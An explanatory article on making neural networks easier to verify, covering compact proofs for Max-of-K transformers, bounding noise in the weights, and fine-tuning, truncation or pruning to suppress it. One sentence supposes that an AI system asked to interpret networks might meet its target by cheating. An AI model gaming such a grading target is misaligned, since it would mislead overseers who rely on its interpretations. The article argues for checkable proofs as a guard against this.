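# Training neural networks to be easier to verify through weight sparsity and noise suppression

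## What it means to verify a neural network, and where training comes in

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematical statements about a trained network's behaviour, such as that it answers correctly on at least a certain share of inputs, or that no input in some set produces a forbidden output. Such proofs take a lot of work. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts automatically until the outputs are good, and ordinary training doesn't favour weights that a person or a program can easily reason about. Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can understand, has the same problem. One response is to change the training so that it produces networks with fewer and simpler working parts. Researchers have tried setting most weights to zero, penalising complicated mechanisms,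 and removing small leftover weights that do nothing useful.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total at each position. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at a position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

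One of the two kinds of layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of MLP layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. The nonlinearity also makes proofs harder, because a ReLU is either on or off, and a proof that covers many inputs at once may have to handle both cases.

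Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, using a separate weight matrix for each. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and divides it by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive attention weights that add up to one. The head averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at i. A model "attends" to a token when the attention weight on it is large.

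The Bau Lab, a university research group, credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, with the idea of the residual stream and a useful way of splitting an attention head into two circuits. The QK circuit (queries and keys) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (outputs and values) determines what an attended token contributes to the output.

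In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a very small transformer trained to report the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. The model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Its vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 63, and its vectors have length 32. With K = 4, it has 8,320 weights. The prediction comes from the last position, so the last number in the sequence supplies the query. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. Average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92 percent.

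All the copies use much the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. In a sequence with one 40 and three 39s, it therefore still puts a little over half of its attention on the 40. The OV circuit then copies whatever the head attends to. Copying is unreliable only for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, and a random sequence of four numbers rarely has a maximum that low.

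### Circuits, ablation and superposition

In interpretability, a circuit usually means a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. The QK and OV circuits are exceptions, since each is a complete path through an attention head.

Ablation is the standard way to check such a claim. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), and sees what changes. In the Max-of-4 models, part of the attention score depends on a number's position in the sequence, not its size. When Gross and colleagues set that part to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent, so the models barely use the order of the numbers.

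Larger networks are seldom so tidy. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that it would be convenient if every neuron responded to one recognisable feature of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. The paper's small ReLU networks did this when the features in their synthetic data were sparse, meaning that each feature was absent from most inputs. Features stored this way interfere with one another, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU has to filter out the interference. Anyone who examines a single neuron in such a network sees parts of several mechanisms at once.

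### Testing a sample and proving a theorem

People usually measure how well a network works by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. A random sample gives a good estimate of the average error rate but can easily miss rare failures. A model that fails on one input in a million will pass a test of a thousand random inputs about 999 times out of 1,000. Verifying a network means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

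In the podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, host Filan suggested to Gross, the paper's lead author, that hard-to-find failures are the reason to want proofs at all. Gross agreed, and added that if people use a powerful AI system to interpret networks, they need a target that the system cannot meet by cheating. Anyone can check how short a proof is and how good a bound it establishes, whereas a plausible label on a neuron is hard to grade.

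The theorems of Gross and colleagues all have the same form. Write M for the model, t for an input sequence, l for the correct answer and f for a score, which here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem states that the average of f(l, M(t)), taken over the whole distribution of inputs, is at least some number b. The proof has two components:

- a program C, which takes the model's weights and returns a number;
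- a general argument Q, which shows that for any weights M′ whatever, C(M′) is no larger than the true average score of M′.

Running C on the actual weights gives b = C(M), and Q guarantees that b is a valid lower bound. Q applies to every model of the same architecture, so one set of proof strategies could work for all 151 copies.

Q is short even compared with a list of the weights, so the record of running C makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues measure that length in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and in how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the model and the input. A proof is compact if checking it takes little computation, regardless of how long someone spent studying the network to find it. The other measure is tightness, the ratio of b to the model's true accuracy.

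Two extreme proofs show why both measures matter. A program that returns zero without looking at the weights takes almost no computation, but its bound is trivial. Brute force, which runs the model on every input, gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Other proofs that need no understanding fall between these extremes. For example, running a perfectly accurate model on half of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong gives a bound of 50 percent with half the computation. A proof based on mechanistic understanding has to improve on this trade-off, and the size of the improvement is a measure of the understanding. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and turned into a way of grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies ideas about good explanation from the philosophy of science to interpretability, presents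 compact proofs as a test of the accuracy and simplicity of explanations produced by any other method.

Filan pointed out that an average is an odd thing to bound if you worry about rare disasters. Gross replied that the proofs sort inputs into cases, bound the worst outcome in each case, and then combine the cases according to how likely they are. The same strategy can easily be used with a different weighting, or to seek a guarantee that no bad input exists, though the resulting bounds may be much worse. The proofs also have a small gap, which Gross and colleagues acknowledge and leave to later work, because Q is about real numbers while computers use rounded ones.

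### How one insight shortens the proof

For Max-of-4, brute force means checking 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, which Gross said takes a minute or a minute and a half. Every extra number in the sequence multiplies the count by 64, so the computation grows exponentially with the context length, the number of tokens the model takes in. For K = 20, Gross, speaking to Filan, compared the running time with the training time of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which greatly understated the computation needed. The paper's estimate is 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, about 2⁷⁰ (roughly a billion trillion) times the compute used to train the earlier GPT-3.

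Knowing that the model gets the right answer by attending to one token is enough to remove the exponential from the proof. That token is the largest in the sequence, but Gross says the first saving does not depend on knowing this. The proof can treat every other token as a source of error.

On the sequence 12, 40, 7, 23, the model is correct if the logit for 40 is higher than every other logit. To rule out a wrong answer such as 39, a proof must show that its logit is lower than the logit for 40. Each token in the sequence raises or lowers the logit for 39 relative to the logit for 40, and the attention head's total contribution is the average of these effects, weighted by attention. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so a simple proof could assume that all the attention goes to the token that most favors 39. The resulting lower bound on accuracy is 0 percent, because a head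 that ignores the maximum gets the answer wrong. A useful proof must account for how much attention each token can receive.

With that tie in place, a mixture of different small numbers is never the worst case. In the example, the 7 could be changed to a second 12, or the 12 to a second 7. If position is ignored, the gap for the original sequence lies between the gaps for these two altered ones, so one of them must be at least as hard for the model as the original. Repeating this step leads to what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the final token and one other. They prove a version of the claim that a one-layer attention-only transformer is right on an input if it is right on every pure sequence that uses only that input's tokens and shares its maximum and final token. The proof deals with position separately, by assuming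 the least favourable order.

There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose three tokens from the vocabulary. For each choice, the program must also account for how many copies of the third token appear. It saves work by multiplying the relevant weight matrices once in advance. If v is the vocabulary size, k the sequence length and d the vector length, the amount of computation falls from order v^(k+1)·k·d to order v³·k², so it no longer grows exponentially with the sequence length.

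| K | Brute force (FLOPs) | Cubic proof (FLOPs) | True accuracy | Bound from the cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 99.5% | 88.4% |

These are averages from Gross and colleagues for a vocabulary of 64. Above K = 4, they estimated the true accuracy by sampling because the brute-force check is infeasible. For Max-of-4, the cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. For Max-of-20, it finishes in under two minutes. The program would return a valid bound for any weights in this architecture, but the bound might well be useless for a model that worked by some other method.

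Gross and colleagues also built 100 strategies that run in less than cubic time and use more of the mechanism. The best bounds among these average about 70 percent on Max-of-4 and take roughly 2²¹ FLOPs to compute. Across all the strategies, shorter proofs give weaker bounds, but among proofs of similar length, the bound is tighter on models that the explanation fits more closely. The main obstacle they identify to going further is structureless noise, the part of the weights that an explanation leaves out but a proof must still bound.

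### Three grades of result

Claims to have understood a network can mean different things, and the Max-of-K models illustrate the differences. The weakest claim is to have a readable circuit, a description of the mechanism that a person can follow, such as "Larger numbers draw more attention, and the head copies what it attends to." Such a description can be clear and still be wrong, or cover only part of what the network does.

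A circuit has stronger support if it passes an ablation test, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the network still does the task. Passing is evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the unmodified model computes. This evidence is limited because the test tries particular replacement values, such as zeros or averages, usually on a sample of inputs. The test also needs a penalty on size, because an "explanation" that consists of the whole network passes perfectly. Gross makes this point about causal scrubbing, a related test that randomises whatever an explanation treats as unimportant.

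To prove a bound, one assumes that the unexplained parts of the network take the values that do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Gross compares the task to explaining how a person grows. One would have to describe the growth processes and also establish that no molecule anywhere in the body acts like a poison, even in a tiny dose. Interpretability research spends little time on showing that harmful effects like these are absent. Gross told Filan that if the aim is certainty that a network will never do some particular thing, then with existing techniques "we're nowhere close to being able to do that".

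Proving a bound also does not make a circuit readable. Brute force gives the tightest possible bound on Max-of-4 without explaining how the model works. A compact proof requires understanding the model.

### Changing the network instead of the proof

The Max-of-K work keeps the trained weights fixed and improves only the proof. Gross does not expect this approach to succeed on large language models as companies now deploy them. At most, he expects brute force with a few near-identical inputs merged, such as two capitalisations of the same word. He is more hopeful about very high-stakes uses, where a developer might accept considerable extra cost and alter the model to fit whatever partial explanation exists. There he sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, only a great deal of difficult work. At the time of the interview, he was already advising projects that fine-tune networks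 (train them a little further) to suppress the noise that gets in the way of a proof.

Research on training for verifiability generalises this idea by training networks that are easier to analyse when analysing an existing one takes too much work. A weight-sparse transformer, in which almost all the weights are exactly zero, has far fewer connections to trace. Other training methods aim to make networks easier to check with automated verifiers, which are programs that search for a proof without any human account of the mechanism. Either way, the resulting theorem or circuit applies only to the network with the altered training. The effort is therefore useful only if that network is still capable enough to use, or if what people learn from it also holds for networks trained in the normal way.

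## Why small leftover weights make proofs fail

The shortest Max-of-K proofs give weak bounds largely because of weights that seem to do nothing. The rule "larger numbers draw more attention" describes nearly everything in the QK circuit, but it's hard to prove with little computation that the rest stays small in every combination.

### Splitting the attention scores into structure and remainder

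If we ignore position, the attention scores in a Max-of-4 model form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each number that could come last in the sequence (the query token) and a column for each number the head could attend to. The table is the product of four matrices: the embeddings of the query tokens (64 by 32), the query matrix and the key matrix (32 by 32 each), and the embeddings of the attended tokens (32 by 64).

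A table has rank one if the entry in row i and column j is always a_i × b_j for some lists a and b. A 64 × 64 table has 4,096 entries, but if it has rank one, the 128 numbers in the two lists are enough to describe it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, and each piece's singular value measures its size. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the first singular value is just over 7,440 and the second is just under 15. Across all 151 models, the first is about 620 times the second on average.

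The large piece is easy to interpret. Its list for the query tokens, which Gross calls the query direction, is nearly constant, with every entry close to 1/8, so the scores hardly depend on which number comes last. Its list for the attended tokens, the size direction, rises steadily with the number. Together, the two lists raise the score by about 7 each time the attended number increases by one. The head divides this by √32 to get about 1.24, and exponentiating that gives the factor of 3.4 by which attention grows.

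Gross told Filan that he thought the network does better if this rank-one piece replaces the whole QK circuit. The remainder is therefore useless by the standard of an ablation test, but a proof still has to bound it because it isn't zero.

Subtracting the large piece from the table would mean computing the table first. With v for the vocabulary size and d for the vector length, that takes on the order of v²d operations. A cheaper proof splits the four matrices before multiplying them:

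1. Take two rank-one pieces out of each embedding matrix, and one out of the query matrix and the key matrix. Each embedding matrix is now a sum of three parts, and each of the other two is a sum of two parts.
2. Expand the product, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms.
3. Compute 35 of these terms exactly. Each contains at least one rank-one factor, which makes the whole term rank one and therefore cheap.
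4. Bound the last term, the product of the four leftover matrices.

The entries of the leftover matrices look much like random draws from a bell curve. This is the structureless noise of the Max-of-K models.

### Why the worst case grows faster than the typical case

Suppose four 64-by-64 matrices contain only the entries +1/8 and −1/8, with each sign chosen by a coin toss. An entry in the product of the first two is a sum of 64 terms, each +1/64 or −1/64. Most of these terms cancel, so the sum is typically only √64 = 8 times as large as one term, or about 1/8. The same thing happens in the next two multiplications, so a typical entry of the final product is still about 1/8.

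A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries can't account for cancellation, so it has to bound the absolute value of a sum by the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality). Sixty-four terms of size 1/64 could add up to 1, so the bound is 1 after one multiplication, 8 after two, and 64 after three. Each multiplication makes the bound too large by another factor of 8, for a total factor of 512 over all three.

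A method that ignores signs can't give a smaller bound, because it can't distinguish matrices with random signs from matrices with all positive signs, for which every entry of the final product would be 64. The obvious way to account for the signs is to do the multiplication. The excess also grows with size. For matrices of width n, the bound is too large by a factor of √n per multiplication, which is 64 at a width of 4,096.

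### Measured bounds on the Max-of-4 remainder

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the proof needs a bound on the largest gap between two entries in the same row of the remainder. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues compare four such bounds for the model they examined most closely.

| What the proof computes | Order of cost | Row difference |
|---|---|---|
| The full product, then its largest row difference (exact) | v²d | 1.85 |
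| The full product, then twice its largest absolute entry | v²d | about 2.0 |
| Part of the product, then an inequality for the last multiplication | vd² | 5.67 |
| The inequality at every multiplication, with no products | vd | 97 |

The second method works because two entries between -1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. It saves no multiplication, but its result is close to the exact value, which suggests that the rows have no special pattern.

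The inequality in the other two methods concerns a product AB. The difference between two entries in row r of AB is at most

Σₖ |A_rk| · maxᵢⱼ(B_ki − B_kj),

which multiplies the size of each entry in row r of A by the largest row difference in the matching row of B, and adds up the results. To get 5.67, the proof multiplies some of the four matrices together to form A and B and never computes AB itself. It benefits from any cancellation within A and B and misses only the cancellation in the last step. (This version also takes the first two singular pieces out of all four matrices. Without that, the bound is 7.94.) The recursive version applies the inequality at every step. It needs only one pass over the weights, but it misses all the cancellation.

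For comparison, the score rises by 7 points for each increase of one in the number. The true remainder can offset about a quarter of that gain. With a bound of 5.67, the proof can still show that a 40 scores higher than a 39, but with a bound of 97, it cannot rule out that the head attends more to a 27 than to a 40. Strategies that use on the order of vd² operations to bound the attention remainder certify an average accuracy of 67.5 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for those that use on the order of vd.

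The recursive method takes fewer operations than the full product. The difference hardly matters in a model this small, but in a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would be a factor of about 50,000.

In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, Gross tried several standard tools from linear algebra on the same remainder, and they did no better. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the row difference can't exceed √2 times this value. For the remainder as a whole, that gives a bound of 10.7. Using the product of the largest singular values of the four leftover matrices (about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4) instead gives about 43. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) takes only one pass over the weights, but its bound of 2,732 is useless because the size direction separates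 the smallest number from the largest by only about 440 points. Gross also remarks in the slides that most existing interpretability work glosses over small noise, and asks whether anyone even wants an explanation of it.

### Proof length, understanding and tightness

The attention remainder is one of several places where a proof can be made shorter by accepting a looser bound. Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on their 151 models. The 100 strategies that are shorter than the cubic proof each combine one of ten ways of bounding the attention remainder, one of five ways of handling the direct path (the last token's own effect on the output, which bypasses the attention head) and one of two options for a further choice.

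To measure understanding separately from proof length, Gross and colleagues counted unexplained dimensions, the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's claims about its structure are right. Brute force assumes no structure and treats the model as a list of 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, which gives 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. Longer proofs tend to use less understanding, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. Some of the correlation holds by construction, because a proof that assumes less structure has to check more cases.

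The evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound is more independent, because it compares different models under the same strategy. For proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, faithfulness was measured by the ratio of the first singular value to the second. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the bound as a share of true accuracy was about two percentage points higher for every increase of 100 in that ratio. The ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation.

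Gross and colleagues could not shorten the OV circuit's part of the proof. The circuit has to copy 64 different tokens through vectors of length 32, so a rank-one summary is not enough. They had to multiply out its matrices to bound it, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how it does the copying.

Gross told Filan that "annoying error terms" take up essentially all of the proof, both for Max-of-K and for networks that learn group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic). Checking that an idealised model gets the right answer takes very little computation. Nearly all the work goes into bounding how far the trained network departs from that ideal.

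### Weights that matter to another circuit

The remainder in Max-of-K appears to have no function anywhere in the model, so a developer could shrink it by fine-tuning. Gross expects larger networks to contain noise that is harder to remove. Some weights contribute nothing to the behaviour under study but are essential to a different one, and setting them to zero would break the circuit for that other behaviour.

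Superposition produces noise of this kind. Suppose a network represents each feature as a direction in a space of d dimensions. A circuit that uses one feature takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. The result also includes a little of every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to it. At most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but a network can have far more that are nearly perpendicular, even without careful arrangement. This is because two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,000, and much larger values are extremely rare.

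Proving that a particular set of vectors is almost orthogonal takes a lot of computation because the claim covers every pair. For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the direct check takes about 50 million dot products of 1,000 multiplications each. An argument that random vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal isn't enough to prove this, because it allows for exceptions and trained weights aren't random. Gross told Filan that a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

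He suggested derandomisation instead, which means choosing the vectors by a rule that limits their overlap. One such rule takes the d coordinate axes and the d rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular, and scales every row to length one. Any two of these 2d vectors have a dot product of 0 or ±1/√d. One pass over the weights can confirm that they follow the rule, so nobody has to check every pair. Ordinary training doesn't produce vectors like these, so someone would have to rearrange the network to use them.

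### Nonlinearities

Multiplying matrices becomes a problem when a nonlinear function separates them. Filan questioned whether the multiplication alone was a concern, since a few matrix multiplications take little compute compared with running a model on every possible input. Gross agreed that this is tolerable even in large networks.

In the Max-of-K attention circuit, the four matrices are next to each other, so one multiplied-out table is valid for every input. With a layer of n ReLUs in the middle, no single table works for every input, because the layer has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own table. Gross agreed with Filan that the proof then takes about as much work as running the model on every input. The alternative is to bound how errors pass through the layer, but these bounds compound, as they do when the triangle inequality is applied repeatedly.

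Gross gave an example from networks that do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The MLP layer in these networks approximates an integral by adding up the areas of boxes under a curve. The researchers know where the network puts the boxes, but not why the errors from boxes that are too tall so nearly cancel the errors from those that are too short. The proof therefore can't use this cancellation, and its bounds are poor.

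*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later project that includes Gross, looked at the same problem in a small language model that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activations at many layers as combinations of a few features from one shared list. In principle, a proof can replace the network with this description and bound the resulting error layer by layer. If the error entering a layer is at most ε and the layer magnifies differences by at most a factor of K, the error leaving it is at most Kε plus any new error from that layer. When K is greater than one, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

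Some of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. To avoid considering every combination, the proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for only 30 percent of the summed absolute contributions of all the features on average. Penalizing the other features during crosscoder training raised this to 60 percent and barely worsened the reconstruction of activations. Reaching 80 percent increased the reconstruction error by about 20 percent. The language model stayed the same throughout. The method gave meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer, but its bounds for the whole model were still vacuous.

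### Estimating the remainder instead of bounding it

The conference slides by Gross and colleagues list three possible remedies for compounding errors: fine-tuning, sampling and heuristic arguments. Fine-tuning changes the network and can keep the proof. Sampling and heuristic arguments leave the network unchanged, but they give up the worst-case guarantee and so provide something weaker than a proof.

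Filan proposed computing randomly chosen entries of the remainder and checking that they are small. This takes little compute, because a single entry needs only about 2d² multiplications. If all the sampled entries are small, most of the others probably are too. But a sample of 64 entries out of 4,096 would miss a single large one more than 98 percent of the time, and one large entry could be enough to make the model wrong on sequences containing that pair of numbers. Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with, but he had not settled the details. For example, several paths through a network can share a matrix, so it isn't obvious whether to sample separately for each path.

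A heuristic argument goes further and treats the unexplained numbers as random unless there is a reason not to. For the coin-toss matrices, it would give the right typical size, 1/8, without multiplying anything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that funded the Max-of-K project, is trying to develop a general theory of such estimates. ARC calls the hypothetical algorithm that would produce them a heuristic estimator. Given a mathematical expression and a formal argument about it, the algorithm returns a best guess at the expression's value. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), by researchers at ARC and Boston University, proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its guesses in some class of cases were predictably too low, it should have raised them already. The paper also uses two estimation problems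 to demonstrate barriers to building an accurate estimator. Gross thinks one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and use default estimates for the rest, though he said this is his own view and not ARC's.

This approach doesn't guarantee that the estimate is at least as large as the true value. A proved bound of 97 is very loose, but the true value can't exceed it. An estimate may be much closer and still be too low, especially if the supposed noise has some structure.

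The Max-of-4 remainder has some structure. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values from the same distribution and repeated this 100 times. The largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so an estimate that assumed random entries would have been almost 30 percent too low. The errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues hypothesize that when the maximum is large, the runner-up is usually further behind, so a little noise there does less harm and training has less effect on it.

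An error of that size is harmless in this model, but it shows that weights with a bell-shaped distribution are not necessarily random. Explanations that treat part of a network as irrelevant have failed similar tests before. Filan recalled that when researchers tested some of their own explanations with causal scrubbing, the explanations held up less well than expected.

Estimates are easier to justify when the weights really are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. Even for these, it leaves open whether such methods can match sampling when the network is very deep. It describes trained networks and networks with weights chosen by an adversary as a key challenge. The paper suggests that in both cases, separating the structure from the randomness will probably require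 access to the process that produced the weights, such as a record of the training run.

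## Removing leftover weights by fine-tuning and truncation

In March 2025, Gross described to Filan his proposal to fine-tune a network until its noise is small enough for a proof to succeed. The idea dates back to at least October 2024, when it appeared in the Topos Institute's slide deck *Compact Proofs*.

Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why small random errors don't build up across layers. Changing the network to make these errors smaller would reduce the damage they could do in the worst case, even if no such explanation exists.

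A proof can succeed with some noise left in the network. Gross told Filan that the proofs for group-operation networks involve computing how much slack an idealised model has, then checking that the real network differs from the ideal by less than that. In the Max-of-4 attention circuit, the slack between neighbouring numbers is 7 points, the amount the score rises from one number to the next.

### What halving the remainder would do

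The hard part of the Max-of-4 attention table to bound is the product of four remainders, one from each matrix. If fine-tuning halved every remainder and left the structured parts alone, this product would shrink by a factor of 16. The bounds on it would shrink by the same factor, because they are computed by multiplying the sizes of the entries. The bound that takes one pass over the weights would fall from 97 to about 6.1, and the one that needs more computation would fall from 5.67 to 0.35.

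A bound of 6.1 is just under 7, so even the method that uses the least compute could then show that a 40 draws more attention than a 39. It would be nearly as good as the higher-compute method is on the original models, where the low-compute and high-compute strategies certify 31.6 and 67.5 percent accuracy, respectively. The low-compute strategies should therefore make up much of that difference without using more compute. This estimate is only arithmetic, and it assumes that the fine-tuned model still works.

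Even strategies of the same general kind that multiply out the attention table exactly, and so have no such remainder to bound, certify only about 70 percent. They lose the rest through other worst-case assumptions that suppressing the attention noise would do little to address, such as choosing the least favourable final token separately for different parts of the model.

Halving the remainders only halves the terms that combine one remainder with three structured parts. This does no harm in Max-of-4, because the structured parts have rank one and the proof computes every such term exactly. It would matter in a network whose structured parts are too complicated to multiply out. Suppose a proof can use only the sizes of the structured parts and remainders, and that each structured part has size 10 and each remainder has size 1. The total error is then at most 11⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641, of which 4,000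 comes from terms with a single remainder and 1 from the product of all four remainders. Halving the remainders reduces this bound to about 2,155, an improvement of little more than a factor of two.

### Ways to shrink the remainder

The most drastic method is truncation, which replaces a matrix with its structured part and throws the rest away. In Max-of-4, it would be enough to change the query and key matrices. The largest rank-one piece of the attention table can be written as

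E_q a bᵀ E_kᵀ,

where E_q and E_k hold the embeddings of the query tokens and the attended tokens, and a and b are lists of 32 numbers. If a developer replaces the product of the query and key matrices with abᵀ, the table keeps its size direction exactly and has no remainder left to bound. The two matrices contain 2,048 weights, and 64 numbers take their place.

Fortunately, the embeddings can stay as they are, because the OV circuit and the direct path use them too. Attention needs only a couple of directions from the embeddings, but the OV circuit has to distinguish 64 numbers, and cutting the embeddings down to suit the attention circuit would probably stop it from working.

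Truncation requires an explanation in advance, because someone has to decide which part of the matrix is structure. Nobody can yet do this for the OV circuit. Truncation also discards any structure the explanation missed. The explanation may have missed some even in Max-of-4, where the remainder is measurably less random than it looks. Further training, with the truncated matrices held in their simple form, might let the other weights make up for a small loss.

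A developer can prune a network without an explanation of how it works, by setting the smallest weights to zero and retraining the rest. This can lower a worst-case bound because there are fewer terms to add up. In the example of the four coin-toss matrices, if each column of the last three had only 16 nonzero entries, no sum would have more than 16 nonzero terms, and the bound would fall from 64 to 1.

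A small weight isn't necessarily useless. A rank-one pattern can be spread over every entry of a matrix, so each weight is part pattern and part noise, and pruning by size removes some of both. Changing coordinates before pruning can help. Rotating the query and key vectors together leaves every attention score the same, so a developer could align one axis with the useful direction. A layer of ReLUs doesn't allow this, because rotating its neurons changes what the layer computes. Retraining may also add new noise to the surviving weights.

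A gentler method is to train the network a little further with a penalty on the size of the remainder added to the loss. The developer still has to identify the structured part, but a mistake does less damage than under truncation, because training tends to keep a weight if removing it would raise the task loss by more than it lowers the penalty.

The penalty has to shrink the quantities that the proof uses. In the Max-of-4 model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the remainder of the finished table has a Frobenius norm of only about 12. The four leftover matrices have norms of a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, whose product is 1,932, and a proof that avoids multiplying the matrices has to use them separately. A penalty on the table alone might leave those matrices as large as before, so the bounds that take little compute would hardly improve. Penalising a single matrix can also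 fail. Halving the query matrix and doubling the key matrix changes none of the scores, but it would reduce a penalty that applied only to the query matrix. A penalty on the sum of squares can leave a few large entries, which may be enough to spoil a worst-case bound.

The remaining option is to include the proved bound in the loss, as some work on automated verifiers does, so that the network is trained to increase the number that the program C returns. This takes the most preparation because the whole proof strategy has to exist first, but the bound stays valid however strongly training optimizes it, since Q covers any weights.

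A bound on accuracy is a poor training target because it comes from counting sequences, and the count usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly. Log-loss changes smoothly because it depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. Gross and colleagues say their proofs can be adapted to log-loss with only a little work. Even so, training on the bound could sacrifice actual performance for provable performance. Judged by the bound alone, a network that is right on 75 percent of inputs and provably right on 74 percent beats one that is right on 99.9 percent and provably right on 70 percent. The loss would also have to reward actual performance.

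### Noise that another circuit needs

Suppressing the remainder only makes sense if nothing else in the network uses it. Suppose features A and B have directions of length one with a dot product of 0.03, and each has a circuit that reads it. When B is active at strength one, A's circuit picks up an error of 0.03. Halving B's strength would halve this error, but also the signal that B's circuit relies on. B's circuit would still pick up 0.03 from A, so its error would double relative to its signal.

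Chris Olah and colleagues (2025) use the term "interference weights" for connections between features that exist only because the features are in superposition. A developer can't simply delete such a connection, because it has no weight of its own and is a by-product of weights that useful circuits share.

Gross proposes derandomization for this kind of noise. He told Filan that he imagines taking things that "happen to work on average" and shuffling the network around so that they work systematically. The interference would remain, but a proof could bound it with little computation.

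The rule based on a Hadamard matrix shows roughly how much this would achieve. With 1,024 dimensions, it provides 2,048 directions that overlap pairwise by at most 1/32. If ten other features are active at strength one, their combined interference with a circuit is at most 10/32, or about 0.31. With random signs, the interference is typically about 0.1, but the bound of 0.31 holds for every combination. The bound grows as more features become active. With 16 others active, the circuit could read 0.5 whether or not its own feature was present, so no threshold would reliably distinguish the two cases.

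Rearranging a trained network in this way would change it substantially. The features would have to move relative to one another, because rotating them all together preserves every dot product. The weights that write and read the features would have to change to match. Gross didn't give Filan a procedure for doing this.

### Evidence that networks can do without the remainder

The results from small models are encouraging but limited. Gross had the impression that the Max-of-K network does better with a rank-one QK circuit, but he gave no figure. Zeroing the positional part of the attention score produced a measured gain of 0.01 percentage points. That is less than a tenth of the usual variation between random seeds, so it is better read as no change than as an improvement.

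An older result comes from modular addition. A network that has learned this task represents each number as an angle on a circle at several frequencies, which set how fast the angle grows as the number increases. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on a few key frequencies. Removing all the others from its output scores lowered its loss, which is good evidence that they weren't helping. But the experiment edited the network's outputs, not its weights, so it didn't produce a network that is easier to prove things about.

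The closest evidence that removing noise tightens a proof is the comparison across random seeds, in which models with an attention table closer to rank one tended to have tighter bounds. However, those models differed by chance, and nobody had deliberately made the table closer to rank one.

Fine-tuning a network to suppress its noise is a plausible proposal, but no one appears to have published a result in which they did this and then proved a tighter bound. In the interview, Gross said that the best possible proof would probably be different for a derandomized and fine-tuned network, but that he hadn't run the numbers.

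### A proof about a different network

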